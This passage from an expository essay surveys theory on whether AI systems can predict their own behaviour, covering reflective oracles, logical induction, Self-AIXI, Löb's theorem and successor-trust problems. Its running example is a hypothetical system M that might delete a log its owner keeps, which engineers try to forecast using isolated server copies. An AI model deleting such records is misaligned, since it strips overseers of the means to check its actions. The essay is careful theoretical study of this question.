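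The engineer can get closer by cloning the whole server, with its files, tools and notes, and cutting the clone off from the network so the copy of M can't do any real damage. She then has to supply whatever M would have fetched from outside, which may include emails that nobody has written yet. But she can run copies of M on many slightly different versions of the server. If they all leave the log alone, M's choice probably doesn't depend on the details she got wrong.

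### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially even though the system is deterministic. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) argues that an AI agent can't in general determine its own prediction horizon, the longest time over which its forecasts stay accurate.

The argument begins with a standard formula. If the agent measures the starting state with an error of ε, the error after time t is at least Cεe^(λt), where C is a constant and λ is the rate of growth. If the agent can tolerate an error of δ, its horizon is

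T = (1/λ) ln(δ/(Cε)).

If C = 1 and the error doubles every hour, a forecast that starts with an error of one millionth stays within a tolerance of one tenth for about 17 hours. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only 10 hours, at least while the error is small enough to keep growing exponentially.

Ganguly then argues that finding the horizon is uncomputable, because the agent would have to check its forecasts at every future time, and relates this to the halting problem. Proving this would require a reduction that turns any program into an environment whose horizon reveals whether the program stops, which Ganguly doesn't give. The formula also counts against the claim. The halting problem is hard because there is no general way to know when to stop waiting for a program to finish. Here, the error must exceed the tolerance by time T, so an agent that knows λ and C has only a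 limited time to check.

An agent that must handle every possible environment without being told those constants probably does face an undecidable problem, because an environment could contain a running program that throws everything into disorder if it ever halts. The undecidability would then come from the halting problem, and chaos would add nothing to it.

Ganguly also uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. He infers that the agent may be unable to prove that its forecast errors stay small at all times. Some statements about all times are unprovable, but it doesn't follow that this one is. In a chaotic system the statement is false, and a single bad forecast is enough to disprove it.

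Ganguly also suggests that language models drift in long chains of reasoning for the same reason, though only as an illustration and without measurements. For M, the formula is useful mainly because it separates two sources of error. A frozen copy with the same bits and arithmetic starts with ε = 0, and an error of zero doesn't grow, so chaos doesn't limit how far ahead the engineer can forecast M's own computation. But she never knows exactly what users and other machines will send to M. If M's surroundings are chaotic, better measurements will extend her forecast only slowly.

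## Can a system hold accurate probabilities about its own behavior?

A contrarian system M falsifies any definite forecast of its behavior that it reads by doing the opposite, but it can't do the opposite of "50%". Using probabilities still doesn't guarantee that an accurate forecast exists. If M's reaction to the forecast jumps suddenly at some threshold, such as 50%, there may be no correct probability.

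Researchers have found two ways to handle such jumps. One is an imaginary device that sometimes answers at random, which makes M's behavior random too. The other is a real but extremely slow program whose forecasts stay close to the jump and are right on average over many days.

### An oracle that may answer at random

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult about things they can't compute themselves. The standard example tells a program whether any ordinary program stops. Such an oracle doesn't solve self-prediction. As Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles*, it can't in general predict programs that can also consult an oracle, so a contrarian program can still do the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

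Their reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle and may also flip coins. Each question names a program T, which outputs 0 or 1, and a number p. The question is whether T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle's answer, O(T, p), is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it must meet two conditions:

- If Pr(T = 1) > p, then O(T, p) = 1 with certainty.
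- If Pr(T = 1) < p, then O(T, p) = 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds. It makes a new random choice each time a program queries it.

Let 1 stand for deleting the log and 0 for keeping it, and suppose M is the program that outputs

1 − O(M, 0.5).

M queries the oracle on whether it is more likely than not to delete the log, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so M deletes the log with probability 1 − q. If q is less than 0.5, M probably deletes the log, but the first condition then requires q to be 1. If q is more than 0.5, M probably keeps the log, but the second condition then requires q to be 0. The only consistent value is q = 0.5, because M then deletes the log with probability exactly 0.5, and the oracle may answer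 at random.

The oracle's probability of answering yes, q, depends on the threshold in the question. If M uses a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same reasoning gives 1 − q = 0.3, so the oracle answers yes 70% of the time and M deletes the log in about 30 of 100 rollouts. Querying the oracle twice doesn't help M either. If M deletes the log only when the oracle answers no to the 0.5 question twice in a row, the probability of deletion is (1 − q)², which equals 0.5 when q is about 0.29.

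M can even use the oracle to estimate its own probability of deletion. It asks whether the probability is above 0.5, then above 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, halving the range each time. But no finite number of questions gives the exact value. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) says this is how the oracle avoids the diagonal argument.

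The drawback of this escape is that the oracle's answers don't predict M's next action. In the first example, M keeps the log whenever the oracle answers yes and deletes it whenever the oracle answers no, so anyone who read the answers as forecasts of the next action would be wrong every time. The answers count as correct only because they concern a probability that is exactly one half.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

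For one program that asks one question about itself a fixed number of times, the proof is short. Let r(q) be the probability that the program outputs 1 when the oracle answers yes with probability q. In the examples above, r(q) was 1 − q and (1 − q)². It is always a continuous function, because a small change in the oracle's odds makes only a small change in the program's odds. There are three cases:

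1. If r(1) is at least p, the oracle can always answer yes.
2. If r(0) is at most p, the oracle can always answer no.
3. Otherwise r(0) is above p and r(1) is below it, so r(q) equals p for some q in between, and the oracle can answer yes with that probability.

A full reflective oracle has to answer every question about every program, and all these answers may depend on one another. Fallenstein and Taylor's group therefore needed a more powerful tool, an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Their proof considers complete guesses, each of which assigns every question a probability that the oracle answers yes and every program a probability that it outputs 1. The two conditions and the programs' instructions determine which guesses can follow a given guess. By the theorem, at least one guess can follow itself, and such a guess describes a reflective oracle.

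One condition of Kakutani's theorem is that if two guesses may follow a given guess, every blend of the two may also follow it. The oracle meets this condition because it can randomize. If it could answer only "always yes" or "always no", the blends between them would be missing, and a contrarian program could make either answer wrong.

### Approximating the oracle

No program can be a reflective oracle, even if it can flip coins. If one were, we could write a contrarian program C that computes how likely the oracle program is to answer yes when asked whether C deletes the log with probability above 0.5. C would go through the possible sequences of coin flips until it had covered 90% of the total probability, then do whatever the oracle program was less likely to predict. C flips no coins itself, so it deletes the log with probability 1 or 0. The oracle program would therefore have to give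 the matching answer with certainty, but C would then do the opposite, which is a contradiction.

However, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of estimates that approaches the right value but never indicates how close it is. The halting problem is limit-computable in the same sense. A program can answer "runs forever" and switch to "halts" if the program it is checking stops. Its answer will eventually be right, but while it is still "runs forever", there is no general way to tell whether it is final. Wyeth and colleagues extend the 2016 result to oracles that handle more than two possible outputs. M could therefore have estimates of its own behavior that approach the right values, but it wouldn't know when to rely on them.

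### Two systems that predict each other

The oracle also resolves the problem of calculating speed, in which a predictor and an avoider each had to simulate the other and each needed more steps than the other. Fallenstein and her co-authors consider the game of Matching Pennies, where two players, F and M, each choose heads or tails. F wins if the choices match, and M wins if they differ, so neither can safely settle on a definite choice.

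With a reflective oracle, neither player has to simulate the other. Let u₁ and u₀ be the payoffs, between 0 and 1, that a player expects from actions 1 and 0. The player writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The player asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability above 0.5, and takes the action the oracle answers with. E may refer to the other player's program, which may refer back to E, but the oracle's answer prevents an infinite regress. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. F's probability for M's choice is therefore exactly right, but F still wins only half the time, as it would by guessing.

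### Uncertainty about a calculation

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about what a known program will do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require us to be at least as sure of a consequence as of what it follows from. So if the digit is a 7, we should be as sure of it as we are that 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated it.

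The same applies when M is deterministic and an engineer knows its code and input. Whether M will perform the deletion follows logically from what she knows, so the laws of probability require her to assign it a probability of 0 or 1. An estimate of 3% before running M violates those laws, but it may be the most sensible estimate she can make in the time she has.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and their colleagues proposed a standard for such estimates, based on a stock market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets a price for every share each day. We write Pₙ(φ) for the price of φ's share on day n and read it as a probability, so a price of 3 cents is a probability of 3%. A theorem prover runs in the background and slowly adds to a list of proven sentences.

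A trader is a program that buys and sells at these prices. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices. They may fall steeply as a price nears 80 cents, but they can't jump from a thousand shares to none at exactly 80 cents. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

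Garrabrant's group proved that a logical inductor exists for every theorem prover. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader with a limited budget, and each day it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist by another fixed-point argument, which is why traders' orders must be continuous.

Many useful properties follow from this condition, because a trader can profit from any systematic mistake. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) give the example of a sentence whose price never settles. If the price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60, and earn 20 cents per share on every swing forever. Every price must therefore converge. A sentence's final price is below $1 if it has no proof, and above $0 if it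 has no disproof.

### What a logical inductor learns about programs

Let m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on be a list of programs that an efficient program can write down. Garrabrant and colleagues proved three results about whether they stop:

- If every program on the list stops, then Pₙ("mₙ stops") → 1.
- If every program provably runs forever, then Pₙ("mₙ stops") → 0.
- If every program runs forever, provably or not, then Pₙ("mₙ stops within f(n) steps") → 0 for any computable function f.

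The first result holds even if running mₙ would take vastly longer than the time available on day n. It doesn't contradict Turing's result, because it applies only in the long run and to whole lists of programs that follow a regular pattern. The probabilities for program 7, or for the first million programs, may be badly wrong.

Suppose an engineer can easily generate an endless list of situations, and M keeps the log in all of them. A logical inductor's price for "M deletes the log in situation n" will then approach zero, long before anybody could run M in that situation. If M instead deletes the log in 3% of the situations, with no pattern that an efficient trader can find, the price will approach 3 cents. Similarly, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents if late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem. A logical inductor thus uses the shortcuts that an efficient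 program can find, and otherwise relies on frequencies.

There is a similar result about consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, the theorem prover's axioms can't prove that they never lead to a contradiction. A logical inductor nevertheless becomes confident that no short contradiction exists:

Pₙ("no proof of at most f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction") → 1,

for any computable f. The price of the full statement, that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction, settles somewhere below $1, since the statement has no proof.

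### Beliefs about its own beliefs

The market also has shares in sentences about the market's own prices. The introspection theorem concerns sentences of the form "today's price of φₙ is between a and b". Choose margins δₙ that shrink toward zero and are easy to compute. Then there are error bounds εₙ, also shrinking toward zero, such that:

- if a + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ;
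- if Pₙ(φₙ) is below a − δₙ or above b + δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") < εₙ.

For example, suppose a logical inductor assigns probability 0.63 to "M deletes the log on day n". On a late enough day, it also assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that this first probability is between 0.6 and 0.7. If the first probability is instead 0.6001 and the theorem's margin is still 0.01, the value is too close to 0.6 for the theorem to guarantee anything. The inductor's estimates of its own probabilities become more precise over time but never exact.

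That imprecision is what saves it from paradox. Let χₙ be the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". Formally, the axioms prove that

χₙ is true if and only if Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8.

If the price were 75 cents day after day, the sentences would all be true. A trader could buy a share each day and earn 25 cents on it. If the price were 85 cents every day, the sentences would all be false, and a trader could sell a share each day and keep the 85 cents. Both traders would exploit the market, so the price can't stay away from 80 cents in either direction. The paradox resistance theorem confirms this for any threshold p between 0 and 1:

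Pₙ(χₙ) → p.

The price may still be very slightly above or below 80 cents on any given day. A trader that knew which side the price was on could profit by buying at 79.9999 cents and selling at 80.0001. But a trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so at prices close enough to 80 cents it places almost the same order on either side. It also can't work out the price beforehand, because the inductor's calculation takes longer than an efficient trader is allowed.

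Suppose a share pays $1 if a system M deletes its log on day n. Each morning M reads the price of that day's share, deletes the log if the price is below 80 cents, and keeps it otherwise. M is deterministic, so the true probability is always 0 or 1, and the price M reads never matches it. But the prices approach 80 cents, and if the outcomes become known soon enough for traders to use them, M has to delete the log on about 80% of days, so the forecasts are calibrated in this sense. If M deleted the log on only half of the days, a trader could sell one share a day at 80 cents, pay out $1 half the time, and earn an average of 30 cents a day.

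The reflective oracle makes M's action truly random, so a probability can be correct on a single occasion. With a logical inductor, nothing is random, and the forecasts are correct only when judged together over many days.

### Trusting tomorrow's beliefs

A sensible reasoner should expect its later beliefs to be better than its present ones. If M learned that tomorrow, after more thought, it would give φ a probability above 80%, it should presumably give φ at least 80% now. In symbols, we would want

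Pₙ(φ | tomorrow's price of φ is above p) ≥ p.

This fails if φ is tomorrow's paradoxical sentence, "on day n + 1, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". Anyone who learns that tomorrow's price will be above 80 cents can conclude that the sentence is false. The probability on the left is then 0 when it should be at least 0.8.

The self-trust theorem avoids this by blurring the threshold. In place of a sharp condition it uses a weight w, which depends on the price on some later day. The weight is 0 if that price is at or below p, rises in a straight line as the price goes up, and reaches 1 at p + δ. Write Eₙ for the value that the inductor expects on day n, and 1(φ) for a quantity that is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

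Eₙ[1(φ) · w] ≥ p · Eₙ[w],

apart from a shortfall that goes to zero as n grows.

The paradoxical sentence no longer causes trouble. If δ is one cent and tomorrow's price is certain to be within a hundredth of a cent of 80 cents, then w is at most 0.01. The left side is 0, because the sentence is false whenever w is positive, and the right side is at most 0.008. The left side therefore falls short by at most 0.008, and the gap shrinks as the price gets closer to 80 cents. For an ordinary sentence whose later price may be well above the threshold, w is often 1, and the theorem justifies trusting that price. Löb's theorem makes self-trust much harder for a system that accepts only what it can prove.

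### No date for the guarantees

All these theorems describe what happens as n goes to infinity. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the speed of convergence are poor, that the algorithm wastes resources, and that it doesn't select which questions to work on. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical".

The definition guarantees nothing by any particular date. If we replace a logical inductor's prices for the first trillion days with nonsense, the result is still a logical inductor, as the same paper proves. A trader can make only a limited profit from those prices, and limited profits don't count as exploitation. M's owner could therefore be using a logical inductor and still have no reason to believe today's forecast about the log.

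I think the theory is still useful for deciding what is impossible. It proves that a computable system can have well-behaved beliefs about its own beliefs, so self-reference by itself doesn't prevent this, but it gives no method for building such a system that works in a reasonable time.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Neither construction so far gives an agent a way to learn about itself from experience. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, learns about its environment from experience. It starts with a list of roughly all the environments that programs can produce, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights after every observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI treats itself as separate from the environment and has no beliefs about what it will do.

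Elliot Catt and colleagues removed part of this separation in 2023 with Self-AIXI, which also has a list of possible strategies and predicts which of them it is following. It predicts how it would behave from the next step on and picks the best next action given that prediction, instead of planning its whole future. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) go further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, where agents use a single list of "universes", each of which describes both the agent and everything around it. The agent predicts its own actions and its observations with the same model, and updates its beliefs after both.

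Such an agent is sure to learn the truth only if its beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, a condition that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993. In simple cases, this means that the agent gives the true hypothesis a starting weight above zero. Suppose M considers only two hypotheses, that it deletes the log in 10% of rollouts and that it does so in 50%. If the true rate is 3%, M will become certain of the 10% hypothesis. If M also considers the true hypothesis, even with a starting weight of one in a million, its predictions will converge to 3%.

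In general, let ρ(h) be the probability that the agent's beliefs give to a history h, and let μ(h) be its true probability. The beliefs contain a grain of truth if there is a constant c > 0 such that

ρ(h) ≥ c · μ(h)

for every history h. In the example, c could be one millionth.

When an agent is part of what it predicts, it is difficult to ensure that its list of hypotheses includes its actual behavior, because that behavior depends on the list. If the actual behavior is missing, we can add it, but this changes the agent's beliefs and may change its behavior to something else that isn't on the list. AIXI has this problem with other AIXI agents. Its hypotheses are environments that programs can produce, and no program can carry out AIXI's calculations, so none of its hypotheses contain an AIXI agent.

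Meulemans and Nasser's team use a list of all universes that a program with access to a reflective oracle can produce. They prove that such a program can also combine the whole list into one prediction, and that another can use this prediction to plan. The agent is therefore also such a program, so a universe that contains it is on the list, provided that such programs can also produce the rest of that universe.

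It follows that the agent's predictions, including those about its own future actions, converge to the true probabilities, except in a set of cases with total probability zero. Here there is even a limit on the total error. Over the agent's whole life, its accumulated prediction loss is at most

−log w,

where w is the starting weight of the true universe. With the usual weights, this is no more than the length in bits of the shortest program for that universe. In a universe without randomness, the agent loses one bit each time it gives a 50% probability to what then happens. If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the agent can be that surprised at most 1,000 times.

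This is a guarantee for finite times, which logical induction lacks, but it is of little use for a system like M. A description of a universe that contains M has to include M's weights. A trillion weights of 16 bits each take 16 trillion bits, unless there is a much shorter way to describe them. The limit doesn't determine when the surprises come, so the agent could predict itself perfectly for years and then fail on the day it deletes the log. The agent also needs a reflective oracle, which no computer can provide.

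Meulemans and colleagues also propose a different oracle and prove that it exists. It answers questions about the agent's own combined prediction rather than about individual programs. It excludes programs that never produce an output, whereas a reflective oracle assigns them arbitrary outputs. However, it requires all agents to start from the same weights and to ask only a limited number of questions per action.

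### Accurate self-prediction and good decisions

Catt's group assumed that Self-AIXI's own strategy was on its list of possible strategies, but didn't construct a list for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct one, and Meulemans and Nasser's team independently did the same.

Catt's group expected Self-AIXI to eventually act as well as an agent that plans its whole future, given a technical condition that they thought all reasonable lists would meet. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this for agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. For some starting weights, such an agent never learns to act as well as its beliefs allow, even though those beliefs contain a grain of truth.

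An agent can predict its actual behavior perfectly and still be wrong about what it would do in situations it avoids, because experience corrects only the predictions it tests. Suppose an agent believes that if it ever opened a backup tool, it would make a series of terrible choices. It therefore never opens the tool, and correctly predicts that it won't. Its belief about what it would do after opening the tool may be entirely false, but the agent never tests it.

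Self-prediction also changes what an agent can infer about others. If M runs on a thousand servers, its choice on one is evidence about what the copies on the others will do. An agent that updates on its own actions can use this evidence. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate. Each would gain by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that expects its twin to choose as it does can reasonably cooperate.

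Wyeth and Hutter's group finds it hard to justify assuming that separate people or systems share the same reflective oracle, but finds the assumption more sensible for a single agent predicting itself. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in language models, which can also predict actions and observations with one model and avoid a regress because they don't simulate themselves. But developers train these models by adjusting their weights on separate batches of text, not by updating a list of universes. Whether this training can approximate the ideal is an open problem, so none of these theorems implies that M's probabilities about itself are accurate, and only measurement can settle how well calibrated a given model is.

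### What 80% leaves open

The M described earlier deletes the log whenever the price of deletion is below 80 cents. A forecaster that announces 80% every day is well calibrated, but M's owner can't use its forecasts to tell which days to copy the log to another machine, because they are the same whether or not M deletes the log that day. Their average Brier penalty is 0.16. A forecaster that gave 100% on the days of deletion and 0% on the others would also be calibrated, with a penalty of zero.

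An engineer can easily make those better forecasts by reading the price to enough decimal places to see which side of 80 cents it is on, since that determines what M will do. Her forecast works because M never reads it. The 80% figure is therefore the best available only among forecasts that M uses to decide what to do.

A lower threshold makes the problem less visible. Suppose M deletes the log only when the forecast probability of deletion is below 0.1%. The forecasts will then approach 0.1%, and M will delete the log on about one day in a thousand. These are exactly the days when the forecast is lowest, but they look like all the others when the forecasts are rounded to one decimal place.

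## What goes wrong when a system reasons by proof about itself?

Suppose M's owner stops accepting estimates such as 3% and instead requires M to prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that a command will leave the log intact before running it. Because M is part of the server it reasons about, some of its proofs will have to be about M itself, such as which command it will choose or whether next month's version will follow the rule. Two theorems of logic cause problems for proofs of this kind.

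### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let S be a theory, meaning a set of axioms with the usual rules of proof. Assume a program can list the axioms and they are strong enough for arithmetic. Proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can code strings, so S can express the sentence "S proves A", written □A. Let ⊥ stand for a plain falsehood, such as 0 = 1. S is consistent if it doesn't prove ⊥, and the sentence ¬□⊥ ("not □⊥") expresses this inside S.

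Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that

if S is consistent, then S does not prove ¬□⊥.

S's inability to prove its own consistency matters little by itself. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency, so the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* point out that such a proof would give us no reason to think the theory consistent. The theorem matters more because it also limits what S can prove about other theories. If S can't prove its own consistency, it can't prove the consistency of any theory that includes S either.

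Martin Löb's theorem, from 1955, concerns the sentence □P → P, "if S proves P, then P is true". Anybody who relies on S's proofs accepts this sentence for every P. Löb's theorem is that

if S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

So S can prove that its own proofs of P are sound only if it can already prove P. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where P is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

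Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists what the proof of Löb's theorem needs. There are three facts about □:

- If S proves A, then S proves □A.
- S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- S proves □A → □□A.

The proof also needs a sentence L that refers to itself, which we can build with much the same trick as a quine. L amounts to "if S proves this sentence, then P", so S proves L ↔ (□L → P). Now assume that S proves □P → P. Then S also proves each of these lines:

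1. □L → □(□L → P), from the definition of L.
2. □L → (□□L → □P), by the second fact.
3. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
4. □L → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → P, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. L, because line 5 is the right-hand side of L's definition.
7. □L, by the first fact, since S has just proved L.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

The proof doesn't depend on P's content, so it also works when P is absurd. A consistent S avoids proving an absurd P only because it doesn't prove □P → P for that P.

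### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It cares only about money, and it knows its own code and the code of its tiny universe, which pays out whatever bill the agent takes. Let A be the bill it takes and U the money it gets. The agent spends some time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form

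(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y).

If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This looks sensible, but an agent that searches for long enough always takes the five. Let P be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

1. Suppose S proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. Then U = 5, so the first half of P is true.
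3. The agent doesn't take the ten, so A = 10 is false. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. S can carry out this reasoning from the agent's code, so S proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no mistake. In formal logic, "If the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true because the agent never takes the ten. If M had to choose between clearing a cache to free ten gigabytes and deleting the log to free five, the same search rule would make it delete the log.

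A limit on the length of the search doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and time. The theorem has a good effect when two copies of a program play the Prisoner's Dilemma and each cooperates if it can prove that the other cooperates. A proof that both cooperate would make them cooperate, so □P → P holds for "both cooperate", and by Löb's theorem they do.

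### Repairs and their costs

The agent above takes the five partly because ten is its default. We could have it search for any proof that gives the value of both bills, shortest proofs first, and take the bill with the higher proven value. In the simple universe it then takes the ten, because the non-spurious proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and hardly get longer when the universe becomes more complicated. If we replace the universe with one that provably does the same thing in a more roundabout way, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

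An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs usually rates an act by the results it expects given that it performs the act. If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, the probability of any result given that it does is 0/0, which is undefined. A little uncertainty makes the probability well defined, but it can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The robot expects going right to end badly because it only goes right when it is broken. If that is why it goes left, it is mistaking the effects of the damage for the effects of going right.

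The agent can also learn from experience what a ten-dollar bill is worth by trying each action occasionally, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Demski and Garrabrant say a good way to ensure that is a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. The rule improves the agent's choices by making it less able to predict itself.

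An agent that explores can still learn the wrong lesson. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A theft committed as a rare random experiment may go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or sees no point in punishing a one-off. But the interviewer would see a policy of stealing in the code and reject the agent, so the agent can't learn the consequences of that policy from the experiment.

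### Predicting an act while deciding on it

Some philosophers would say that the agent's mistake was to predict its own choice at all. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a theory of decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the decider is choosing between. Isaac Levi later defended a similar view with the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

One argument for it concerns betting odds, which we often use to measure how strongly people believe something. But someone who bets on "I will take the ten" can win by taking the ten, so the odds she accepts depend on what she is willing to do and no longer measure a belief.

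Alan Hájek replied in 2016 that such cases show a fault in how the belief is measured, not that the belief is missing. That seems right, since Lloyd could have been 95% sure, from years of lunches in Santa Fe, that he would order the chile rellenos while he was still making up his mind. In 2019, Yang Liu and Huw Price attributed part of the dispute to terminology and defended only a core of the original claim.

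Spohn's advice is attractive as a design rule because an agent that assigns no probability to its own act never has to divide by zero. The rule helps less when something else in the world depends on a prediction of the act. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, a traveler must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he has predicted she will be in. The more she leans toward fleeing, the more likely Death is to be in Aleppo, and the better staying looks.

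*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) models her deliberation as a series of changes in her own probability of fleeing. In one case that probability settles at 0.474, where every option has the same expected value and so all of them are permissible. Her self-forecast is then a fixed point, but it doesn't determine where she should go.

Even if Levi is right, the claim covers only a choice a system is currently making. When an engineer asks M on Monday what it would do with a full disk on Friday, M isn't yet deliberating about Friday's disk.

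### Trusting a successor

Now suppose M is about to install a new version of itself, M′, and has to prove first that M′ will leave the log intact. M can't prove this command by command, because M′ will meet situations that M hasn't foreseen. It does know something general: M′ will run a command b only after proving from S that b leaves the log intact. To get from there to the safety of the log, M needs

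□(b leaves the log intact) → (b leaves the log intact)

for every b. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only for those commands that M could already have proved harmless by itself.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this problem the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very like itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. An agent that acts only on proofs from S can't approve a successor that does the same.

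A system M can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Given a formal theory S, let S₁ be S plus the axiom "if S proves A, then A" for every A, and let S₂ be S₁ plus the corresponding axioms for S₁. If M reasons in S₂, it can trust a successor that reasons in S₁, which can trust one that reasons in S, but the chain ends there. To allow for a hundred upgrades, M would need a hundred such layers of axioms at the start, and it would lose one with each upgrade.

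The obstacle also arises in much simpler tasks. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers a machine that may act once it has verified a sentence A₀, and that builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same theory. The assistant reports that it has proved A₀. Although the machine has information that the assistant reasons correctly, it still has to check the proof line by line before it may act. The same restriction applies to the machine's own calculations. If it has a short proof that some astronomically long calculation would produce a proof of A₀, it still has to finish the calculation first.

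An easy fix for those two cases is to accept "S proves A₀" as permission to act, on a par with A₀, but Weaver shows that this isn't enough. The machine might prove "either A₀ is true or S proves A₀" without being able to prove either half, and the new rule doesn't cover that sentence. Or it might need a statement about all numbers but have established only that S proves it for each number separately. No consistent S can always infer "every case is true" from "each case is provable". For example, S can prove that each case of "proof number n is not a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. If proof number n isn't a proof of 0 = 1, a calculation confirms it, and if it is, S is inconsistent and proves everything. If S could then conclude that every case is true, it would have proved its own consistency.

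### Endless chains of successors

The loss of strength need not matter much if the goal is that something never happens. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, constructs theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on without end. Each Tₙ consists of ordinary arithmetic plus one axiom:

If n doesn't code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

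(ZFC is the standard set of axioms for set theory.) For each n, Tₙ can prove by calculation that n codes no such proof, and therefore that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true.

For a "never" goal, M needs only the consistency of its successor M′'s theory. Suppose M′ proved that a command never deletes the log, and the command then deleted it. A record of the run would contradict what M′ had proved. Even basic arithmetic can check such a record, so M′'s theory could also prove that the command deletes the log, which would make the theory inconsistent. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", and "do not delete the log" has the same form. Each theory in the sequence still proves a little less than the one before. But from some point on, they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal,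 a standard measure of a theory's strength, so an agent could start there and hand over to successors forever with no loss on that measure.

Goals of the form "do this some day" are riskier. Suppose M has to back up the log some day, no matter which, and each day's version of M hands over to the next. Each version assumes that whatever its successors prove is true. Today's version can then reason that tomorrow's version will either make the backup or prove that a later version will. Either way the backup will happen, so today's version skips it. Every later version reasons the same way, so no version ever backs up the log.

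This is the procrastination paradox. Every version wrongly believes that a later one will make the backup, but what happens on any given day never refutes this belief, because there is always a later version. Their theory can therefore be consistent and still prove something false. Fallenstein notes that an earlier infinite sequence of theories by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, each proving the next one sound, was consistent but unsound.

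In an online discussion, *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant concludes that reflective oracles and a probabilistic logic by Paul Christiano both fail on this paradox. Another participant finds the paradox hard to take seriously because so many ways of reasoning break down on infinite problems. For any real job, a deadline is a simple remedy. If the backup is due by day 30, the version running that day can't leave it to a successor.

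### Changing the logic

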